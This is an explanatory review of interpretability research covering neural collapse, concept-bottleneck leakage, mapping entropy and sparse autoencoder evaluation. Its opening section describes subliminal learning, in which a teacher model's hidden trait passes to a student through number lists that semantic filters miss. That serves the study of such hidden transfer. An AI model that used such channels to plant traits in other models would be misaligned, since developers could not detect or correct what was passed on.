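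Nothing in the numbers refers to owls, but their frequencies depend slightly on the teacher's instructions. If the trait raises the probability of one number from 1.0% to 1.2%, each number in the output provides only about 0.0003 bits of evidence about the trait, but 10,000 lists of ten numbers provide about 27 bits. For someone who knew the frequencies with and without the trait, that would be enough on average to favor the right explanation by more than 100 million to one. A human reader doesn't know these frequencies, but a student that started with the teacher's weights already has the same links between numbers and animals, and training can exploit them.

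Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced the effect to a direction in the hidden state in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found this direction by averaging the difference between the teacher's activations with the trait instruction and with a neutral one. Removing the direction while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect, and adding it without any instruction produced the effect. Training on the numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. If adding such a direction to the original model couldn't make it favor an animal, the preference for that animal generally didn't transfer to the student either.

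The effect can be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined students trained with LoRA, which adjusts a model through small added matrices instead of changing all its weights. A student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the system message matched the one in training, but in 12.9% when the message was empty. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%. Transfer was weak when the added matrices were very small or very large, and it disappeared when training changed all the weights.

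*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) disputes part of this. In a much smaller model, the trait did transfer when training changed all the weights. It also transferred between different models, which earlier work had mostly failed to show, but far more weakly:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
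| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Tang and colleagues measured transfer as the rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal. When they replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models, so in some models the order or context of the numbers must matter too.

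It is also unclear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that if the teacher loves owls, a student that says "owl" might have learned to like owls or might just have become more likely to mention them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that traits related to the teacher's often increase too. A filter that checks only the text's meaning would miss these changes, so a developer who trains on another model's outputs also needs to test the student's behavior.

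## Does training on broad categories erase finer ones?

Training can make a network's activations coarser before anyone pools, rounds or labels them. Training a classifier only to separate animals from vehicles doesn't require it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its last layer may come to represent them alike. Anyone who wants to reuse the network for another task needs to know whether the difference is gone or just very small.

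### Why a classifier can drop differences within a class

The training loss compares the network's output with the label. If two photographs are both labeled "animal", keeping them apart does not reduce the loss, and giving them the same output tends to reduce it slightly. Suppose the score for "animal" exceeds the score for "vehicle" by 1 for a cat and by 3 for a dog. The usual loss, ln(1 + e^(−gap)), is then 0.313 for the cat and 0.049 for the dog, an average of 0.181. If both gaps were 2, the average would be 0.127. *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) reviews a proof that replacing every output in a class with the class average never increases the average loss.

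The proof concerns outputs, but activations can differ without changing the outputs. In ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the last-layer activation has 512 entries. With five labels, the scores depend on at most five directions in that 512-dimensional space. Differences along the other 507 change neither the scores nor the loss.

### Neural collapse

In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho described what happens when training continues after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training images. The last-layer activations of each class gather around the class average, and the averages move to equal distances from one another. They called this neural collapse. The standard measure of the gathering is

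NC1 = (1/K) trace(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where K is the number of classes, Σ_W records the spread within classes, Σ_B records the spread of the class averages, and † marks a pseudo-inverse, the matrix version of dividing. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, use a simpler ratio for two classes with variances v₁ and v₂ and averages μ₁ and μ₂:

V = (v₁ + v₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²).

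If the averages are 10 apart and each class has a variance of 1, V is 0.01. Neural collapse means that such ratios fall toward zero.

If variation within each class reached zero, all images with the same label would have the same activation in the last layer. With five equally common labels, that layer would carry only the label, which is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, so no probe could distinguish two kinds of image within a class.

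*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) argues that neural collapse may not occur at all in standard training. Many of the proofs that collapse is optimal also assume that training can set each activation freely, whatever the image looks like, so they cannot account for any influence of the images themselves.

### Ten classes recovered from five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested the strong prediction on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. Then they trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it made no errors on the training images.

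The activations collapsed into five clusters by the standard measures. But early in training they had formed ten clusters, one for each original class, which later drew together in pairs. Even at the end, the activations for two images from the same original class were closer on average than those for two images that shared only the merged label.

To recover the original classes, Yang and colleagues worked on one merged class at a time. They reduced each activation to two numbers with t-SNE, which places vectors on a plane while keeping close neighbors together, and split the points into two groups with a standard clustering algorithm. They used the resulting ten groups as labels to train a linear classifier on the full activations, then tested it on new images against their true labels. The method used no original labels, only the fact that each merged class contained two classes. Since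 the groups had no names, Yang and colleagues tried every way of matching them to the original classes and reported the best score.

The classifier got more than 93% of the test images right, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Someone who knew only the merged label and guessed between its two classes would be right half the time. By a sharper form of Fano's inequality, 93% accuracy on ten equally common classes requires at least 2.73 bits of information about the class. Five labels can supply at most 2.32 bits, so the activations must have held more information about the class than the training labels did.

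The 93% comes from training with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.1 and a weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) of 0.0005. Yang and colleagues tried nine combinations of these settings, eight of which brought the training error below 0.5%. They note that some combinations produced clearer hidden groups than others, but they give no rule for predicting which. In a separate experiment on artificial data, weight decay made no difference, while longer inputs and wider hidden layers made the groups more distinct. With longer training on the photographs, the groups were still visible in the activations after 1,000 passes through the data.

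The type of network also matters. DenseNet-121 kept the hidden classes apart, but a VGG network did not, even early in training. The evidence for VGG is the average distance between classes, which could miss a very small but consistent difference.

### How a tiny difference can hold a whole bit

Suppose two merged classes have averages of +5 and −5 on one entry of the activation. On another entry, each merged class contains one hidden class averaging +0.01 and one averaging −0.01, and the images of each hidden class vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.002. If nothing else varies, V is about one millionth, which looks like almost complete collapse, yet the activation keeps nearly the whole bit that distinguishes the two hidden classes. A threshold at zero is five standard deviations from either hidden class's average, so it would misplace fewer than one image in a million.

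If further training shrank both the 0.01 and the 0.002 a thousandfold, V would fall by another factor of a million, but the bit would still be recoverable. V compares the spread within a merged class with the distance to other classes, whereas recovering the hidden classes depends on the gap between them relative to the spread within each.

This makes the bit easy to lose. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would leave the merged label intact, but the best guess about the hidden class would be wrong 42% of the time, and only about 0.03 bits would remain. Rounding can erase the hidden class completely. If a system stores the activation at 8 bits per entry, with a single step size set by the largest entry, the step is 5/127, or about 0.04, so +0.01 and −0.01 both round to zero.

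### Why similar subclasses are harder to recover

Merged classes are easier to recover when they are as different as airplanes and dogs, because a network can hardly learn to recognize both without learning different features for each. Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes merged into 20 natural groups of five. In a group of vehicles, the activations for bicycles and motorcycles were mixed, though both stayed apart from those for buses, pickup trucks and trains. The activations for crabs and lobsters were mixed too. When they merged the 100 classes at random instead, the original classes separated much better. These observations come from t-SNE plots, so a probe trained on the original class labels might still distinguish crabs from lobsters.

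Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* that a network can use paws or wheels to separate animals from vehicles, without needing to distinguish cats from dogs. If the task is instead to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, the network has to distinguish cats from dogs to get the label right. This suggests that training on natural categories is more likely to erase finer distinctions than training on arbitrary ones.

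Their experiments also tested whether a small network does better on a broad task if it trains on finer labels and then adds up their probabilities. Training on fine labels never helped on the CIFAR-10 task with the most redundancy, but consistently helped on the one with the least. On the tasks in between, it helped when training images were scarce relative to the size of the network, while training directly on broad labels worked better when there were more images.

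Fine labels have a clearer advantage when a network is later reused. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) pretrained networks on ImageNet21k, a larger version of ImageNet, then fine-tuned them on the standard 1,000 classes. Accuracy reached 82.51% with all 21,843 of the most specific labels and fell as the pretraining labels became broader. With close to 1,000 pretraining labels, the extra data improved accuracy little compared with training on standard ImageNet alone. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) also finds that the most specific labels work best.

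### Does collapse help or hurt on new tasks?

Galanti and colleagues argue that collapse helps a network learn new classes. They trained networks on 5 to 60 classes, froze all but the final layer, and replaced that layer with one fitted to a few examples from each of five new classes. As the number of training classes rose, the activations of the new classes clustered more tightly and accuracy improved. Tight clusters help because a few examples are enough to locate the center of each.

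Their proof assumes many training classes, many images per class, and new classes drawn at random from the same source as the old ones. Even when these conditions roughly held, V was larger for the new classes than for the training classes in most of the data sets.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion about transfer. They built networks with a deliberately spread-out layer, the encoder, followed by a deliberately collapsed one, the projector. After training on 100 ImageNet classes, they fitted probes to both layers on eight other data sets, including birds, flowers and aircraft. They also measured how often each layer let an unfamiliar image pass as familiar, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images:

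| Network and layer | NC1 (lower means more collapse) | Error on new classes | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17 projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18 encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet18 projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| ViT-Tiny projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

The collapsed layer was worse for learning new classes but better for detecting images from outside the known classes. The two layers differ in more than their degree of collapse, though, because Harun and colleagues fixed the projector's weights in advance. Compared with ordinary networks, the design cut VGG17's transfer error from 49.5% to 41.9% but left ViT-Tiny's almost unchanged. Much of VGG17's gain also depended on replacing batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics from the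 training batch. With batch normalization kept, the error was 52.0%.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring collapse on different data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, found that a linear probe did better on a *new* task when the existing network's activations collapsed more by class on that task's data. This is largely expected, because both measures reflect how well the layer separates the new classes. On the *original* training data, less collapse was associated with better transfer, but only up to a point. An untrained network has very little collapse and transfers badly, because its activations don't separate any classes well.

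How fine the new task is relative to the old labels probably also matters. Li and colleagues fitted linear probes to the last layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The probes reached 90.9% on breeds of cats and dogs but only 44.8% on models of aircraft. ImageNet's labels include more than 100 dog breeds and only a handful of aircraft types, so training on them rewards telling terriers apart but not airliners. Retraining the whole network raised the aircraft score to 83.5% and lowered the pet score to 86.3%. The photographs therefore contained much more information about the aircraft than the probe could read, but the last layer may have either erased that information or kept it in a form too faint or complicated for a linear probe.

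### Networks trained without labels

Self-supervised networks learn from unlabeled data, for example by matching two altered copies of the same photograph, so they have no fixed set of categories to collapse into. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) measures the spread of these networks' representations in a way that helps reconcile the earlier results. For each pair of classes, it takes only the variance along the line between the two class averages and divides it by the squared distance between those averages.

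Suppose two class averages are 10 apart, and each class has a variance of 1 along the line between them and 400 in all other directions combined. V, the total variance divided by the squared distance between the averages, is 4.01, which indicates no collapse. The directional ratio, which counts only the variance along the line, is 0.01. Luthra and colleagues prove that if the averages are known, assigning each image to the nearer one has an error rate of at most about four times the directional ratio, or 4% here. The variance in other directions does not harm this task, and another task may require it.

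In four kinds of self-supervised training, the directional ratio fell from roughly 0.5–2 to 0.03–0.13, while the ordinary ratio fell only modestly. Luthra and colleagues also trained networks on artificial images that varied independently in color, background, shape and size. The directions that separated values of one property became nearly perpendicular to those for another, so all four properties could be read from the same activation. Unrelated properties of real photographs may not separate as neatly.

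### Which layer to store or reuse

Later layers can make information about a new question easier for a simple probe to use, but they can't add any. The best layer to probe is therefore often before the last one, after the network has done the useful computation but before it has discarded what the original labels didn't need. Researchers use the term "tunnel effect" for late layers compressing activations that are already separable, which makes the network perform worse on unfamiliar data.

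*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that the best layer to probe is earlier when the new data differ more from the original training data. *Superior Molecular Representations from Intermediate Encoder Layers* (2025) found that fine-tuning models of molecules from the best intermediate layer improved results by 8.5% on average and helped in about 71% of combinations of model and task. For some tasks the gain was 2% or less. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) found that the best choice is often a combination of several layers, which varies by task.

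Someone with labeled examples of the new task can compare layers directly, ideally using separate examples to choose the layer and to score it. Li and colleagues suggest picking the layer with the lowest NC1 on the new data. Later layers can still be worth keeping if part of the network will be retrained. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of an image model and removed the layers after it, accuracy fell, and removing more layers lowered it further.

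Storing only the last layer of a classifier trained on broad labels is risky if nobody knows what questions will be asked of the data later. Earlier layers are safer but larger. For a standard photograph, ResNet-18's last-layer activation has 512 numbers, while a layer with 256 filters on a 14-by-14 grid produces 50,176. Averaging over the grid would cut this to 256 numbers but discard most of the information about position. If there is only room for the last layer, storing it at high precision makes small differences within a class more likely to survive. Because such differences can survive, a company that trains on broad labels to keep sensitive subgroups out of its stored activations should check that nobody can recover those subgroups by clustering.

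## How much of an activation do selected neurons, concepts and sparse features preserve?

Researchers can simplify a layer's activations by keeping only a few neurons, translating the activations into human-named concepts, or rewriting them as a short list of learned features. All three methods discard information, and some common scores make the loss look much smaller than it is.

### Mapping entropy

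The simplest method is to keep some of a layer's neurons (the entries of its activation) and drop the rest. One way to score such a selection is by its mapping entropy, which physicists developed for simplifying models of large molecules. It measures how well one could use the kept neurons alone to reconstruct how often each state of the whole layer occurs.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, each either positive or negative. The table gives the probability of each joint state, followed by the probabilities that an observer would reconstruct from one neuron alone:

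| State (first, second) | True probability | Rebuilt from first neuron | Rebuilt from second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| + − | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| − + | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| − − | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.175 |

The first neuron is positive half of the time. An observer who sees only that neuron can't tell + + from + −, so they divide the 0.5 equally between the two states. Mapping entropy is the KL divergence between the true probabilities p and the rebuilt ones p̄:

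S_map = Σ p ln(p/p̄).

For the first neuron, this is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.096 nats, because the other two terms are zero. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) For the second neuron it is 0.051 nats, so by this measure the second neuron is better to keep.

Shannon's measure ranks them the other way round. The uncertainty that remains about the full state is 0.597 nats with the first neuron and 0.642 with the second. To see why, let n be the number of full states that share a kept state, and P the probability of that kept state. Each rebuilt probability is P/n, so ln(p/p̄) equals ln n + ln(p/P). Averaging this over all states gives

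S_map = E[ln n] − H(full state | kept neurons).

Here every kept state merges two full states, so the first term is ln 2, or 0.693. Subtracting 0.597 gives 0.096, and subtracting 0.642 gives 0.051. So when every selection merges the same number of states, the one with the lowest mapping entropy loses the most information in Shannon's sense.

*Low-resolution descriptions of model neural activity reveal hidden features* (Aldrigo, Menichetti and Potestio, 2024) uses a slightly different form of the formula and applies the measure to a simple memory network. With ten neurons and two stored patterns, the best sets of three consisted of neurons that interacted strongly with one another. This fits the formula, since neurons that change together have a low joint entropy.

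Dropping a neuron that behaves like a fair coin, independent of all the others, doubles the number of merged states and adds ln 2 to the conditional entropy. These two changes cancel in the mapping entropy, so it shows no loss, while Shannon's measure shows a loss of one bit. If the neuron is just noise, mapping entropy is the more useful measure. But if the neuron records whether a photograph was taken indoors, and half of the photographs were, dropping it would erase that fact without changing the mapping entropy.

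### Choosing neurons in trained networks

Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) tested the measure on trained networks in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*. They recorded only whether each neuron's output was positive or negative, which let them count states without choosing bins but discarded the size of every output.

The first tests used pairs of networks in which a large "student" imitates a small "teacher". One teacher had two hidden neurons and its student had ten, while another had five and its student had 25. When the student contained five exact copies of each teacher neuron, the best selections of two and five student neurons included one copy of each teacher neuron. Training produced copies that differed slightly, and the smallest selections that represented every teacher neuron equally then had four neurons for the first student and 15 for the second.

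The result for exact copies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the preference for complete selections seems to come from sampling noise. The teacher's neurons respond to perpendicular directions in normally distributed inputs, so their signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. With unlimited data, a selection that left out one teacher neuron would also have a mapping entropy of zero. In a finite sample, chance differences in frequency raise this entropy slightly, by about 0.00003 nats for the 30,000 examples used with the smaller pair.

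In a more practical test, Mele and colleagues used a network with 30 hidden neurons that distinguished randomly shifted handwritten 1s from 7s. They kept only the selected neurons and compared the network's accuracy with its accuracy when they kept the same number of randomly chosen neurons. With about 3 to 12 neurons, the selected subsets gave much higher accuracy than most random ones and were often close to the best. Every subset of two neurons did poorly, and the choice made little difference when many neurons were kept.

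The method used no labels, so the neurons' activity alone contained some evidence of which ones were useful. The reason low mapping entropy would identify them is less clear. Useful neurons may respond to the same structure in the images and therefore vary together. Mele and colleagues didn't compare their method with pruning methods that use labels, and the network was tiny by current standards.

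### Predicting through named concepts

Neurons rarely correspond to anything a person would name. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem by first predicting a list of human-chosen concepts, such as "has a red wing" or "has a hooked beak", and then using them to predict the label. A person can read the concepts and correct any that are wrong.

If the concepts are hard (each a yes or no), the rest of the image can't affect the answer. One standard data set describes 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes. Those attributes could carry up to 112 bits, and naming a species takes at most 7.6 bits. But if two species differ only in a feature that isn't on the list, they have the same attributes, and the model has to guess between them.

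Many models instead use soft scores, such as 0.9 for "probably yes". These can carry information that has nothing to do with the concept's name. Suppose the correct label is "yes" whenever at least one of two concepts is present, and training gives the first concept these scores:

| First concept | Second concept | Label | Score for first concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Either | Yes | 0.9 |
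| Absent | Present | Yes | 0.4 |
| Absent | Absent | No | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the score identifies the first concept correctly every time. But the difference between a score of 0.4 and one of 0.1 also reveals the second concept, an effect researchers call leakage, so the score alone is enough to determine the label.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it by comparing the score with the true concept. For a concept c, its score ĉ and the label y, the concepts-task leakage is

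CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ;y) − I(c;y)] / H(y)).

If the two concepts in the example are independent and each is present half the time, the true first concept accounts for 38% of the label's entropy and the score accounts for all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A second measure, interconcept leakage, compares the information that two scores share with the information that the true concepts share.

Accuracy alone can't detect this problem. Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy, then replaced all the predicted scores with the true concepts. The last column shows how far accuracy fell below that of a final classifier trained on the true concepts:

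| Data set and model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table, scores from 0 to 1 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.0 points |
| Artificial table, unlimited scores | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Simple 2D shapes, more weight on concepts | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.0 points |
| Simple 2D shapes, less weight on concepts | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| Simple 3D shapes, more weight on concepts | 100% | 100% | 0.0 points |
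| Simple 3D shapes, less weight on concepts | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

The second model in each pair had learned to depend on the extra information in its scores, so it performed worse when given correct concepts. Both leakage measures identified the leakier model in every pair and were close to zero for models with hard concepts. Across eight versions of five data sets, concepts-task leakage correlated with the shortfall at 0.49 to 0.84. The lowest correlation was for photographs of skin lesions, one of the two real-world data sets.

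The estimation method matters here, as it does for other estimates of mutual information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose a different measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* and find that the measure's stability depends on which classifier is used.

A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts to predict labels. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated leakage for four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image rather than its concepts.

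### Can leakage be harmless?

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect. In an example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumor's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may encode that information in the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly changes the information about spread that the model uses.

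*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) takes the opposing view. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts must lose accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections. To achieve this, the paper proposes penalizing errors that the model makes during training when all its concepts are set to their true values. The representation as a whole should keep the relevant information that the concepts lack, and the information belonging to each concept should stay in that concept's own part of the representation.

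Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that correcting a concept can raise the average squared error by an arbitrarily large amount, even when the second of these conditions holds exactly and the first holds as closely as desired.

Training with all the concepts corrected also doesn't stop predictions from getting worse when users correct only some concepts, as they probably will when there are hundreds. Suppose a model predicts the number of left-wing markings minus the number of right-wing markings, and a bird has one of each. If the model misses both, it still correctly answers 0. Correcting only the left-wing count changes the answer to 1. Verghese and colleagues report that adding a penalty for each correction that makes the prediction worse greatly reduced this problem without lowering accuracy.

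### How a sparse autoencoder works

A concept bottleneck can only use concepts that someone thought of beforehand, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its own features from a model's activations. Its dictionary usually contains more features than an activation has entries, because networks seem to store many features as overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

The autoencoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. It then sets most of the strengths to zero, for example by keeping only the largest 64. To rebuild the activation, it multiplies each remaining strength fᵢ by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds the results to a constant vector b:

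x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

The error is x − x̂. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the squared error small while keeping the number or total strength of active features low.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4.5) and a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder takes the dot product with each direction, the strengths are 3, 4.5 and 5.4. Keeping only the largest gives the reconstruction 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32), with an error of (−0.24, 0.18). That error is only 0.3% of the activation's squared length. But the activation (3.24, 4.32) also has a largest strength of 5.4, along the same direction, so the two activations can't be distinguished from their reconstructions.

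Real dictionaries compress much more. An activation in Qwen-2.5-7B has 3,584 entries, or 57,344 bits at 16 bits each. With a dictionary of 14,336 features, specifying which 64 are active takes about 590 bits, and storing their strengths at 16 bits each takes another 1,024. The code is therefore about a thirty-fifth the size of the original activation, although much of the activation's capacity may never have been used.

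Researchers can also use the features to estimate how much a network has compressed its own information. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) calculate each feature's share of the total activity and take the exponential of the entropy of these shares. Four equally active features give four "effective features", or two per neuron in a layer of two neurons. But the count depends on the dictionary. If an autoencoder learned two identical copies of one feature, the measure would count them as two.

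### Putting the reconstruction back

The *loss recovered* test replaces the original activation with its reconstruction while the model runs. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, define it as

loss recovered = 1 − (L_rebuilt − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original),

where each L is the model's average loss when predicting the next token. L_zero is the loss when a vector of zeros replaces the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0%.

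Loss recovered can look high because replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss so much. Suppose the loss is 2.0 nats with the original activation, 2.5 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros. Loss recovered is 95%, but perplexity has risen from 7.4 to 12.2, an increase of 65%. As with quantised models, even a much smaller rise in perplexity can accompany a substantial loss of factual knowledge. Reporting the increase in loss itself is therefore more informative, and testing the abilities that matter is better still.

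### A single direction can dominate the score

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that autoencoders can explain 99.6% of the variance in GPT-2's activations and 99.96% in Qwen-2.5-7B's, and shows that these figures are misleading. The Qwen autoencoder missed 33% of the variance outside a single direction.

That direction comes from massive activations, which are huge values in a few entries at certain token positions. They can be nearly the same whatever the text, and they draw attention from other tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, one direction held 70–99.9% of the variance. If w is that direction's share, and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, then

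total error ≈ (1 − w) × error in everything else.

In GPT-2, w is 0.97 and the autoencoder misses about 14% of the remaining 3%, so the total error is about 0.4%. This is a real case of the problem in the earlier two-entry example, where the score was high even though the one entry that mattered was lost. Across the models tested, autoencoders with 64 active features left 12–33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

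Massive activations also affect which features look important. Suppose the large component is (10, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 10 rebuilds it exactly. So do two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 6.25, because their vertical parts cancel. If training limits only the number of active features, and the limit leaves room for a second one, training favors neither solution.

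If a researcher then removes one of the two features, the vertical parts no longer cancel and the model's predictions get much worse. The removed feature looks important, but another training run may have divided the component differently. The table shows how many of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had a close match in another run:

| Model | Variance in main direction | Matched, limit on number of features | Matched, penalty on total strength |
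|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 97.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

The penalty helps because the two-feature solution has a total strength of 12.5, versus 10 for the single feature. Another remedy is to remove the main direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of matched features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside the main direction by up to 33.9%, and the damage from putting the reconstruction back into the model by up to 44%. But across the whole dictionary, only 44–68% of features had a match.

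This problem is worse in some published dictionaries than in others. Delisle and Tan report that the error outside the main direction was typically 2.1 times the total error in Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02–1.05 times in three other collections. For Qwen Scope, the ratio was about 99 on unfiltered activations. It fell to about 1.03 after they removed the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths, which roughly imitates how Qwen Scope's developers prepared their training data.

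### Two definitions of explained variance

Even without massive activations, researchers can report different scores for the same reconstruction because they calculate the score differently. The usual method divides the total squared error over all activations by the activations' total squared distance from their average. When Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research examined the software packages SAELens and SAEBench, they instead divided each activation's squared error by its squared distance from the average, then averaged the ratios.

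Suppose one activation has a squared distance of 100 from the average and a squared error of 1, while another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. The first method divides the total error by the total distance, 1.5/101, so the reconstruction explains 98.5% of the variance. The second method averages the two activations' relative errors, 1% and 50%, and gives 74.5%. The second method gives more weight to activations near the average and is less sensitive to a few enormous ones, but it doesn't measure a share of the total variance.

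Heimersheim had mixed the two methods of calculating explained variance when comparing k-means clustering with autoencoders, before another researcher, Josh Engels, pointed out the difference. K-means clustering replaces each activation with the center of its cluster, so only one "feature" is active at a time. At first, clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance in a small model's activations, which only autoencoders with more than 100 active features could match. When the same method was used throughout, clustering explained 72–87%, less than the better autoencoders.

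The two definitions gave roughly proportional errors in this test, so either would be adequate for comparing autoencoders on the same activations. The corrected result is still a useful baseline, because if simple clustering can explain most of the variance, a high score is not strong evidence that the activations consist of combinations of sparse features.

### What the error contains

In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that a large part of the error was predictable from the original activation, so losing it may matter more than losing random noise would. They compared this unexplained structure to dark matter. They fitted a linear function to predict the error vector from the activation. The part the function predicts is the linear part of the error, and the remainder is the nonlinear part.

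An autoencoder's error may be predictable because its dictionary lacks some features. If the autoencoder ignores one direction completely, its error along that direction equals the activation's own component, which a linear function of the activation can predict perfectly. Shrinkage can also make the error predictable. An autoencoder that returned exactly 90% of every activation would leave an error equal to 10% of the activation, which is perfectly predictable even though no feature is missing. This shrinkage is a known side effect of penalizing the total strength of the features.

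O'Neill and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders trained on a single subject would leave less of the activations unexplained. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Gemma-2 models for about 195,000 medical questions and compared them with general-purpose autoencoders of similar size. The medical autoencoders explained up to 20% more of the variance and left a smaller linear error. This suggests that part of the "dark matter" consists of specialized features that a general-purpose autoencoder has no room for. A larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear, so adding more features of the same kind may not remove it.

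A description can also be wrong even when the reconstruction is accurate. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for birds and another for penguins, and the penguin feature's direction includes the bird direction. The autoencoder can then rebuild the activation for "penguin" without using the bird feature. Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone who searched for birds using only the bird feature would miss the penguins and could not detect the mistake from any reconstruction score.

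*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability between runs among the main failure modes of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features and features that never activate.

### Finding unknown features with a partial dictionary

Tests of sparse features on known concepts have been discouraging. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations. One used 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on sparse features did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations. In the other, which covered 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts more accurately than sparse features did. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

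Peng and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to the information lost in reconstruction. That loss can't fully explain them, because a simple classifier can sometimes use a coarser representation more easily. The experiments suggest that any such benefit was too small to make up for the information the autoencoders lost.

Their main argument, however, is that these tests evaluate the method on the wrong task. Someone who already knows which concept to look for can collect examples and train a probe. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, because it produces a list of candidates. For example, researchers have used one to search for concepts that predict how many people click on a news headline, and another to examine what a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

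A dictionary doesn't have to be complete to suggest hypotheses. If one training run happens to find a feature, the researcher can test the hypothesis it suggests on new texts or by changing the activation. Reconstruction error doesn't make a confirmed feature less real, but it does limit how many the researcher will find.

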